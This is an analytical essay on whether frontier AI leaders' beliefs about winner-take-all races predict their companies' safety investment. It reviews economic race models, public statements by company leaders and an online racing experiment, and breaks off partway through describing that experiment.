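# Do AI leaders' beliefs about winner-take-all outcomes predict their safety investment?

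## The question and what would count as an answer

A few companies train the world's most capable AI systems and compete to reach each new level first. Their leaders also warn that the technology could end in catastrophe. Umoh wrote in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (September 2026) that such a warning must eventually "lead to a decision about what a company will actually do differently".

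People often explain the race between AI companies by their leaders' belief that the company that finishes first will take nearly everything. A leader who believes this has a reason to skimp on safety, because a company that stops to make its models safe may lose nearly everything. But someone who thinks the prize is that large probably thinks the dangers are large too, which is a reason to spend more on safety. Since the belief could lead to either more or less safety investment, we have to look at what the companies do.

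A *frontier company* is one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists the best-resourced of these companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Elon Musk controls xAI (now part of his company SpaceX), and Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta.

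Most of them have described the danger in strong terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of whether insurers could make AI companies more careful, cites Altman's 2023 statement that the worst case was "lights out for all of us" and Amodei's estimate that year of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe. Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20 percent, according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Hassabis talks more about an upheaval ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized Amodei by pointing out that his own company was ahead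 at the time.

### Three beliefs and two races

"They think it's a race" can mean at least three things, and a leader can hold any one of them without the others.

The weakest version of the belief is that there is a *first-mover advantage*, meaning any lasting benefit from arriving first. The benefit may be modest, such as early customers, a better-known name or easier hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims such an advantage when he says that Anthropic can do more to move rivals towards safer practice if it leads. He adds that a company further back still has some influence, so the leader doesn't take everything.

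A *winner-take-all belief* is the much stronger belief that the first company (or country) to reach some level of AI will get most of the gains and keep them. The usual argument for it relies on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does much of the work of building the next, more capable AI. If each generation speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. A leader who expects to win most of the market and keep it has far more reason to hurry than one who expects to lose it to an imitator a year later.

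The third belief, which concerns rivals rather than the prize, is that somebody else will go ahead whatever we do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and described this way of thinking in a post reported by Fortune (2026). He said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will be as responsible as they are. Someone can accept that theory and still expect the gains from AI to spread widely. A leader might also be certain that the winner takes everything but think that rivals would stop if asked. That leader has a strong motive to propose a pact and little motive to race until the others have refused it.

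Describing the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did, obscures these differences. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A moderate first-mover advantage is enough to create one, even without a winner-take-all prize, if it outweighs the extra risk each company bears by racing. A leader's statement that "if we stop, the others won't" is therefore evidence of the third belief. Counting it as a winner-take-all belief would make that belief look more common than it is, and would make any link between the belief and what companies spend on safety harder to detect.

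AI development involves two races. One is between companies, most of them American, for customers, talent and the lead in capability, and the other is between the United States and China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes that companies in democratic countries first agree on common standards and limits, with coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate and harder step. Amodei asks for restraint in the first race but holds a firm view about the second, writing in the November sequel that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Other proposals try to settle both at once. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay proposing a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly instead of racing in secret.

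Leaders' beliefs can predict differences in their safety spending only if those beliefs differ. Every American company faces the same Chinese competition. If all five leaders feared a Chinese victory equally, that fear could not explain why one spends more on safety than another, though it might explain why they all spend less than they otherwise would. Differences in belief are more likely to show up in what the leaders say about each other than in what they say about China.

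### What safety investment looks like from outside

*Safety investment* is the staff, money, computing power and time that a company gives to making its models safe, including any delay it accepts. Outsiders can estimate it by counting staff, tracking money and computing power, or observing when and how companies release their models, but each method misleads in a different way.

Safety staff are hard to count because the same engineer may train a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to handle harmless ones better, and each company decides which teams have "safety" in their name. Published research is one measure that doesn't depend on how companies label their teams. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, researchers collected the titles and dates of research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, had a Google language model judge from each title whether the work was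 about safety, and estimated how each company's safety share changed over time. They caution against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on the company's front page. This method also doesn't measure how many people did the work, and it leaves out unpublished research.

Spending is less well documented. Epoch AI divided the spending of three AI companies, including Anthropic, into R&D computing, other computing, staff and everything else, but for Anthropic it could not separate out even staff costs. It used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, with no separate figure for safety.

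Computing power is a slightly better measure, because at least one company has published a figure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate it. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July, safety work took about 6 percent of its *R&D compute*, the computing power it uses for research and development rather than for serving customers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Anthropic argued that this low share understates its effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The argument is reasonable, though it is also in Anthropic's interest to make it. The figure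 is therefore most useful for comparing a company's share from one year to the next, if the company keeps publishing it.

Where any extra safety computing comes from also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. A rise in safety's share of computing power could therefore mean that a company gave up part of its lead, or only that its customers got less service. A leader with a strong winner-take-all belief should find the second much easier to accept.

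Another measure is release behaviour, which includes how long a company tests a model, whether it holds one back, and whether it sticks to its *frontier safety policy* (its written rules on which safeguards a model needs at which level of capability) once following it puts the company at a disadvantage. Delay is the most informative measure because it is where safety and racing conflict most directly, but it is easy to misread. A company may postpone a launch because it lacks the chips to serve the model, and describe this as caution. It may also withhold a model from the public while using it internally to build the next one, so the delay doesn't slow the race.

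A harder problem underlying all of these is that safety work can also improve the product. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. A company that solved it would win many customers, so competition should increase spending on it. Work to prevent rare catastrophes brings no dependable commercial advantage, so Trout expects a race to leave it underfunded even while work on problems like hallucination is well funded. If that is right, a company's total safety spending could rise during a race while the part that bears on catastrophe shrinks.

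Trout offers some survey evidence for the split. In one survey, 70 percent of machine-learning experts said that safety research deserved "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday harms such as biased decisions, just as many gave one of those two answers, but fewer said "much more". That fits the idea that catastrophic risk is the neglected part, though the survey measures experts' opinions about priorities, not company spending.

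There is no agreed way to separate safety work from capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that regulators could use to limit the computing power used to make models more capable. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect metric, and preferred to count some harmless work as capabilities work rather than miss real capabilities work. They also designed the definition to work even if companies relabel what they do. The same precaution makes sense when reading a company's own safety figures.

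### Prediction, cause and the two hypotheses

A belief *predicts* safety investment if knowing how strongly a leader holds it helps one guess what the company does. It *causes* safety investment to rise or fall if changing the leader's mind would change what the company does. A belief can predict investment without causing it. For example, falling behind may lead a company's leaders both to talk more about winning and to cut more corners. A company that has already reduced its safety work might also talk about a race to justify the reduction. Leaders' public statements may also differ from their beliefs, because talk of an enormous prize is useful to anyone raising money. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

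The small number of companies is also a problem. If someone ranks the five leaders by the strength of their winner-take-all belief and their companies by safety investment, the second ranking has 120 possible orders. One is the exact reverse of the belief ranking, and four more differ from that reverse by a single swap of neighbours, so a match that close would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. If a second swap is allowed, the figure rises to about 12 percent, so anything short of a nearly perfect pattern is hard to tell from chance. These figures also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the companies as independent when they watch and copy one another.

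Research on pollution gives a reason for caution. Economists in the 1980s found that firms in more concentrated industries, where a few companies hold most of the market, invested more in pollution control. Trout reports that later work contradicted this finding. Pollution is easier to define than AI safety, and polluting industries have many more firms than the AI industry.

Following one company over time avoids some of this, since its founders and original purpose stay roughly the same while its leader's statements change. But the technology also changes, so a company might add safeguards in 2026 because its models had become more dangerous, even though its leader's beliefs about winning had not changed.

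With those limits in mind, there are two hypotheses to test.

The *less-safety hypothesis* is that leaders with stronger winner-take-all beliefs invest less in safety. If second place is worth almost nothing, each week of extra testing risks losing nearly everything. If the hypothesis is right, companies whose leaders believe most firmly in a single winner should have smaller safety teams, shorter tests and looser rules. Safety cuts should follow soon after a rival pulls ahead or a leader starts expressing winner-take-all beliefs more strongly. The cuts should be largest for work that takes time and does nothing for the product. A shortage of cash would explain equal cuts across all departments just as well.

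The *more-safety hypothesis* predicts the opposite sign, because people who expect AI to be powerful enough to decide everything also expect it to be powerful enough to go badly wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei also argues that leading can itself serve safety through a *race to the top*, in which rivals each improve their safety because customers, recruits or the public reward it. He concedes that leading gives Anthropic more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

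Larger safety teams at the companies whose leaders talk most about the stakes would support the more-safety hypothesis, but only weakly, since a company that is ahead and rich can afford them. A better test is whether a company still chooses safety when doing so would weaken its competitive position. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If the record confirms this, and if leaders who care less about winning made fewer such sacrifices, the more-safety hypothesis gains considerable support. If the sacrifices came only when the lead was comfortable, they fit either hypothesis.

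Leaders who fear catastrophe also tend to believe in a single winner, so the effects of the two beliefs have to be separated. The cleanest comparison would be between leaders who are equally afraid of catastrophe but disagree about whether there will be a single winner. Amodei and Musk give similar odds of disaster, 10 to 25 percent and 20 percent, though they were describing slightly different disasters. So if Anthropic and xAI treat safety very differently, their leaders' stated odds can't fully explain the difference, and their beliefs about winning are one of several other possible explanations.

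It is also possible that beliefs predict nothing. If the third belief matters most, leaders will race because they expect their rivals to, almost regardless of how large they think the prize is. Coxon's account somewhat supports this. He said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, but he accused both companies of racing anyway. He is one witness, and he had just resigned in protest. If he is right, the five companies should differ much less in how fast they release models than in what their leaders say.

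The correlation might also be positive for one measure of safety investment and negative for another. A leader who is both frightened and determined to win could hire more safety researchers than anyone else and still refuse to delay a release by a month. Combining the two measures into a single safety score would hide this important difference.

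## What economic models of AI races predict

Economists studied races between companies long before AI, starting with patent races, in which several firms spend money on the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) connects its model of AI competition to that work. Economists used the models of 1979 and 1980 to study how market structure affects firms' research spending and how quickly the invention arrives. In later models, firms could observe each other's progress, so a firm could leapfrog its rival or become discouraged after falling behind.

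Models of AI races differ from models of patent races in two ways. First, modelers have to assume the size of the prize. Patent law determines who wins and how long the exclusive right lasts, but nobody knows how much the first company to build a very powerful AI would keep. Second, the models include a disaster that hurts every competitor, including the losers. We can use these models to ask how a leader who believes in a large prize, a large danger, or both would approach safety.

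### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete for the prize of building the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

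Winning with a safe AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team wins and its AI is safe, the losers each get 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be read as a leader's belief about how winner-take-all the market is, since a higher e means the leader expects the losers to get less.

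Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. The teams are then all alike, and each wins with probability 1/n. We want the Nash equilibrium, the safety level at which no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. So consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

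- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is e·s. The expected gain is therefore ε·e·s/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At equilibrium these are equal, so e·s/μ = 1/n and **s = μ/(n·e)**. If μ/(n·e) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

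With μ = 1 and five teams, e = 0.2 gives s = 1, e = 0.5 gives s = 0.4, and e = 1 gives s = 0.2. In the middle case, a team that cuts its safety from 0.40 to 0.39 raises its chance of winning from 20 to 21 percent. The higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002, but the extra risk lowers it by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the team gains nothing from the cut.

At e = 1, each of the five teams has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the winner's AI is safe only 20 percent of the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.04. It would be 0.2 if all five chose complete safety. But a team that became more careful on its own would mostly lose to less careful rivals.

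Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(n·e − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Both formulas have the same cap at 1. Their formulas for the overall chance of disaster give these figures for five teams and μ = 1:

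| Winner-take-all belief (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. A higher μ always lowers the risk, because cutting corners on safety helps a team less when talent and resources decide the race.

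### What the simple model implies about beliefs

A stronger belief in a single winner lowers safety, as the less-safety hypothesis predicts, but the size of the effect depends on how strong the belief already is. In the worked example without information, safety stays at 1 until e reaches 0.2, then falls to 0.4 at e = 0.5 and only to 0.2 at e = 1. If every leader of a frontier company already thinks that the winner takes most of the gains, differences in how firmly they think so should have little effect on their safety investment.

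The same number, e, also allows for the more-safety hypothesis. Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of winning at 1 and the value of disaster at 0, so e depends on how bad disaster is as well as how good the prize is. It equals the gap between winning and losing safely, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose each leader values winning at 100, losing to a safe rival at 20 and disaster at 0. Then e is 80/100, or 0.8, and with five such teams safety is 0.25. If the leaders come to value disaster at −100 instead, the gap between winning and disaster grows to 200, so e falls to 0.4 and safety doubles to 0.5. A leader who believes the prize is very large can therefore still have a low e if they dread disaster enough.

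Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, so they don't work out what happens when leaders' beliefs differ. The same balancing of gain and loss still applies. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information, both teams choose complete safety if both have e = 0.5, and both choose a safety level of 0.5 if both have e = 1. If one team has e = 1 and the other has e = 0.5, the first chooses about 0.68 and the second about 0.78.

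The moderate team has cut its safety by more than a fifth, although its own beliefs have not changed, because its rival has become more dangerous and losing to that rival is now worse. The strong believer is more careful than it would be against another strong believer, because it now wins about 60 percent of the time and has more to lose from a faulty AI. A comparison of these two teams would show a safety gap of only 0.11, although moving both leaders from moderate to strong belief would lower safety by 0.5. Competition makes companies' safety levels more alike, so comparing companies can badly understate how much race beliefs affect safety at all of them.

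When capabilities are public, the strongest team can be careful up to the point where the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The leader's safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead and e is how much the runner-up minds losing. The leader's own belief about winner-take-all outcomes has no effect in this case. If this case is the closest to today's industry, where companies publish test scores for each new model, then the leading company's safety should be higher when its lead is larger and lower when the runner-up minds losing more.

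The "windfall clause", a pledge by AI companies to donate much of any enormous future profit, is meant to lower e directly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to the Armstrong model. Suppose companies pledge half the prize, and regard money going to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An e of 0.8 then acts like an e of 0.5, because the pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. A leader who expects governments to tax or share out the gains from AI should behave much like one who has signed the pledge.

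### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Armstrong's model, teams have no budgets and no way to drop out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds both. Its firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

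More firms make the outcome more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. With more rivals, each firm shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed. This raises both total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, is catastrophic.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but in larger markets firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

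As a simplified example, suppose that a rival is certain to build AGI, that AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If there is no catastrophe, winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. A firm that stays out expects to lose 20. A firm that enters and wins half the time has the same expected loss from catastrophe but an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, so it expects to lose 16. Entering is therefore better, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

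In this example, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, entering would still be better than staying out by 4. This is the central result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when competitors deploy AGI. Because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, it cancels out of the comparison that determines when each one deploys, so a greater danger doesn't deter them.

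The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the catastrophe is about as likely whatever this particular firm does. In the Armstrong model, a team's own carelessness raises the risk if it wins, so the prospect of a worse disaster makes the team more careful. This is probably the most important difference between these models for our purposes. If a leader says that AI might kill everyone, we can infer little about that leader's likely safety spending unless we also know whether the leader thinks the company's own choices change the odds.

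The firm's expectations of its rivals also matter. In the example, a firm that was sure its rival would stop would stop too, because it would then lose nothing by staying out, whereas building AGI would have a large negative value. The belief that somebody else will go ahead anyway is enough to keep the race going, even if the prize is quite small.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see this as a reason to take companies' calls for regulation seriously without assuming that they are selfless. A firm that expects to lose from a race it is trapped in would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone. They also find that a firm can sometimes help itself by committing credibly to slower, safer development, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry is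 above or below the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms can afford to spend more on both safety and speed. A large safety budget might therefore reflect having few rivals as well as wealth.

### When rivals can hold back

The models described so far give each firm one decision. Real companies release a series of AI models and can react to each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain. In September 2026, partly in response to the calls to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from pausing to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster that would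 end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk may rise as the firm gets further ahead.

*Pacing* in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Whether firms do so depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the rising danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. Two other numbers describe the market: α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β, which is smaller, is how fast its profit shrinks with its rival's progress. They find three outcomes:

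- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing can't last.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.
- Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs, where the firms could end up either racing or pacing safely. One firm starts slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold. If it slows down and its rival catches up and then slows down too, the two can pace safely for good. If the rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate by slowing down temporarily, compared with 0.3448 by racing immediately. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it makes racing the better reply to a rival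 that always races.

In the middle range, two leaders with identical views about the prize and the danger could behave in opposite ways because they expect different things of their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race permanently if any of them breaks it. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make restraint easier to sustain. But even when safety can advance almost as fast as the firms can advance, racing remains a possible equilibrium if the danger is low enough.

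The two market numbers can move the lower cutoff in opposite directions, which complicates the less-safety hypothesis. When a firm gains more from its own progress (a higher α), both cutoffs rise and racing becomes more likely. When a firm loses more from a rival's progress (a higher β), the lower cutoff falls, at least if the hazard is the same at every point beyond the threshold. In the example, raising β from 1 to 1.8 lowers this cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1. When β is high, firms that both race undo most of each other's gains, so they benefit more from a truce. Fierce rivalry could therefore make a leader more interested in a mutual slowdown, though no more willing to slow down alone.

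Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can delay revealing a more capable model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing breaks down once this delay passes a certain length. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information about capabilities increases danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so information lets each one punish the other for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits companies that release several models a year, unless their leaders believe that one particular breakthrough will end the race.

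### How large does the advantage have to be?

We can't use a model with a winner-take-all prize to learn whether a smaller advantage would have the same effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lets the size of the first-mover advantage vary. Two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it first and release it later. If only one firm releases early and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps a share k of the market, with k greater than half, when the other firm enters.

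In the simplest version, testing reveals every fault, so the two firms are better off if both wait than if both release early. Suppose that each system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and that a safe release earns 1 while an unsafe one costs the firm 2.5. Releasing early without testing then loses 0.05 on average in the first period. If later profits count as much as present ones, Choi and colleagues' conditions imply that each firm releases early, whatever the other does, when a firm that releases first would keep more than about 60 percent of the market. Between about 55 and 60 percent, either both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call early release in this range a race driven by "fear of missing out". Below about 55 percent, both wait.

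These particular thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but in general a modest advantage can be enough to make firms skip testing when releasing early is only slightly unprofitable in itself. But Choi and colleagues also find that if testing is poor and the two systems are likely to share the same faults, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of AI companies' hurry comes from competing for a commercial prize. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe would wipe out every company's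 stake, but the companies also compete for the prize, which makes up half of the industry's value.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay once it lowered the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. Three racing companies require a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 points make up for the later profits, and another 0.5 arise because each company counts only its own third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 arise because a company that waits a month while the others don't is less likely to win the prize.

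The strength of the contest in this model can run from a lottery, where arriving early doesn't help, to a pure winner-take-all race. Gan's results for three companies show how much depends on it:

| How much a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
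| about 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| about 2.5 (Gan's main case) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| about 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The main case in Gan's model is far from winner-take-all. A company a year ahead of two tied rivals would win the prize only 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were tied. As in the model by Choi and colleagues, leaders can therefore race hard without believing that the winner takes everything.

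How much of the danger the contest explains depends on whether it is removed first or second. A rule common to all companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 percent. Removing the contest first achieves 91 percent of that reduction. If each company must already count all of the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent. Gan averages the two orders and gets about 65 percent.

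These calculations describe an illustrative scenario, and the contest's large role in them comes partly from the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share. The more likely a company thinks catastrophe is, the stronger its motive must be to race anyway. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, what companies lose by waiting and their neglect of shared danger would be enough on their own to produce the assumed speed. The odds that Amodei and Musk have given are all at or below 25 percent, although neither man was estimating the same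 thing as Gan. If leaders believe their own figures, a winner-take-all belief may explain less of their haste than Gan's main case suggests.

Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one company's restraint will spread. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one company does not change the others' speed, and a large one makes them slow down only part of the way.

### When competition rewards safety

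Companies in most industries compete without abandoning safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers who can judge a product's safety pay less for a dangerous one or don't buy it. A company that causes harm loses its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a commercial interest in safety. Askell and her co-authors think these incentives are the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't compete by skipping safety work. Regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety that a drug company can get away with.

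Askell and colleagues expected these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. Many of the people harmed by an AI system would not be its customers. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed anything a company could pay, which makes the threat of a lawsuit a much weaker deterrent. Customers do reward safety they can see, which fits Trout's point about hallucination.

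They also question whether the first company has an advantage. A company that follows can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Some studies of other industries have found that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. AI development may also have no finishing line. Companies would then still hurry to stay in front, but one with a large lead would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

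Reputation, repeat customers and lawsuits encourage safety because companies expect to face consequences later. If a leader expects a sudden leap that will put one company years ahead, there may be no later round in which customers or courts could punish recklessness. Askell and colleagues note that market forces and liability might then do little to encourage safety. If two leaders faced the same customers and laws, only the one who expected the race to continue would have much reason to care about them. This gives the less-safety hypothesis a second mechanism, separate from the size of the prize, that the other models leave out.

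Where safety does suffer, Askell and colleagues see a cooperation problem. Companies are more likely to solve it if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperating, lose little when a rival breaks its word, gain little from breaking their own, and would all suffer if none of them cooperated. A winner-take-all belief undermines at least two of these conditions, because companies that hold it expect to gain more by breaking a promise and to lose more when a rival does. A shared fear of catastrophe strengthens the last condition. The analysis therefore supports the more-safety hypothesis only where fear of disaster is stronger than fear of losing, or where companies can check on each other.

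### What to look for in the evidence

Most of the models support the less-safety hypothesis, if nothing else differs between the leaders. But they also imply that comparing the five companies is a poor way to detect the effect, because each leader's choices depend partly on rivals' beliefs, and extra conviction matters little once a leader already thinks that most of the gains go to the winner. If belief in winner-take-all outcomes strengthened across the industry, safety should decline at every company, including those whose leaders hadn't changed their minds. Tracking the industry over time should therefore be more informative, if we can account for changes in the technology.

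In these models, fear of catastrophe makes a company more careful when its own conduct affects the danger, but has no effect when the danger seems to come from the race as a whole. The models therefore predict more testing and delay from a company whose leader says "Our next model could be dangerous", but not from one whose leader says "AI could be dangerous, and others will build it anyway", even if that leader is sincere.

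Leaders' expectations about their rivals may matter as much as either belief. When racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, a credible sign that the others would slow down could change a company's behaviour even if its leader's view of the prize stayed the same. A leader who truly believes that everyone is trapped in a race should also welcome binding rules and ways to verify compliance. A leader who calls for a slowdown but opposes the means of enforcing it fits these models less well.

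A winner-take-all belief should show up more clearly in how long a company waits than in how much it spends on safety, because delay is harder to offset with more capability research. When Gan requires every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the companies respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the companies had not sped up. A company can thus report five times as much safety computing while racing faster than before.

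These predictions rest on simple assumptions about what leaders want. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms maximize profit, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society. Askell and colleagues mostly make the same assumption, but they call it a kind of worst case and don't find it plausible. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

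Better motives don't guarantee a slower race, though. In the Armstrong model, e measures how bad a rival's victory would be, for whatever reason. A leader who wants to keep the profits has a high e, and so does one who wants nothing personally but is convinced that the other companies would misuse the technology. The second attitude is close to the one Coxon described at Anthropic. The model predicts the same cuts to safety from both leaders, so we can't tell from low safety investment whether greed or distrust produced it.

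## Experiments on racing and evidence from other industries

The models describe how companies would race if their leaders worked out and made their best move. Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals, dangers and prizes this way. Other fields can provide a large number of competitors to compare, which the AI industry lacks.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched paid volunteers in pairs online and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds.

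In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest won a much larger prize of 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.

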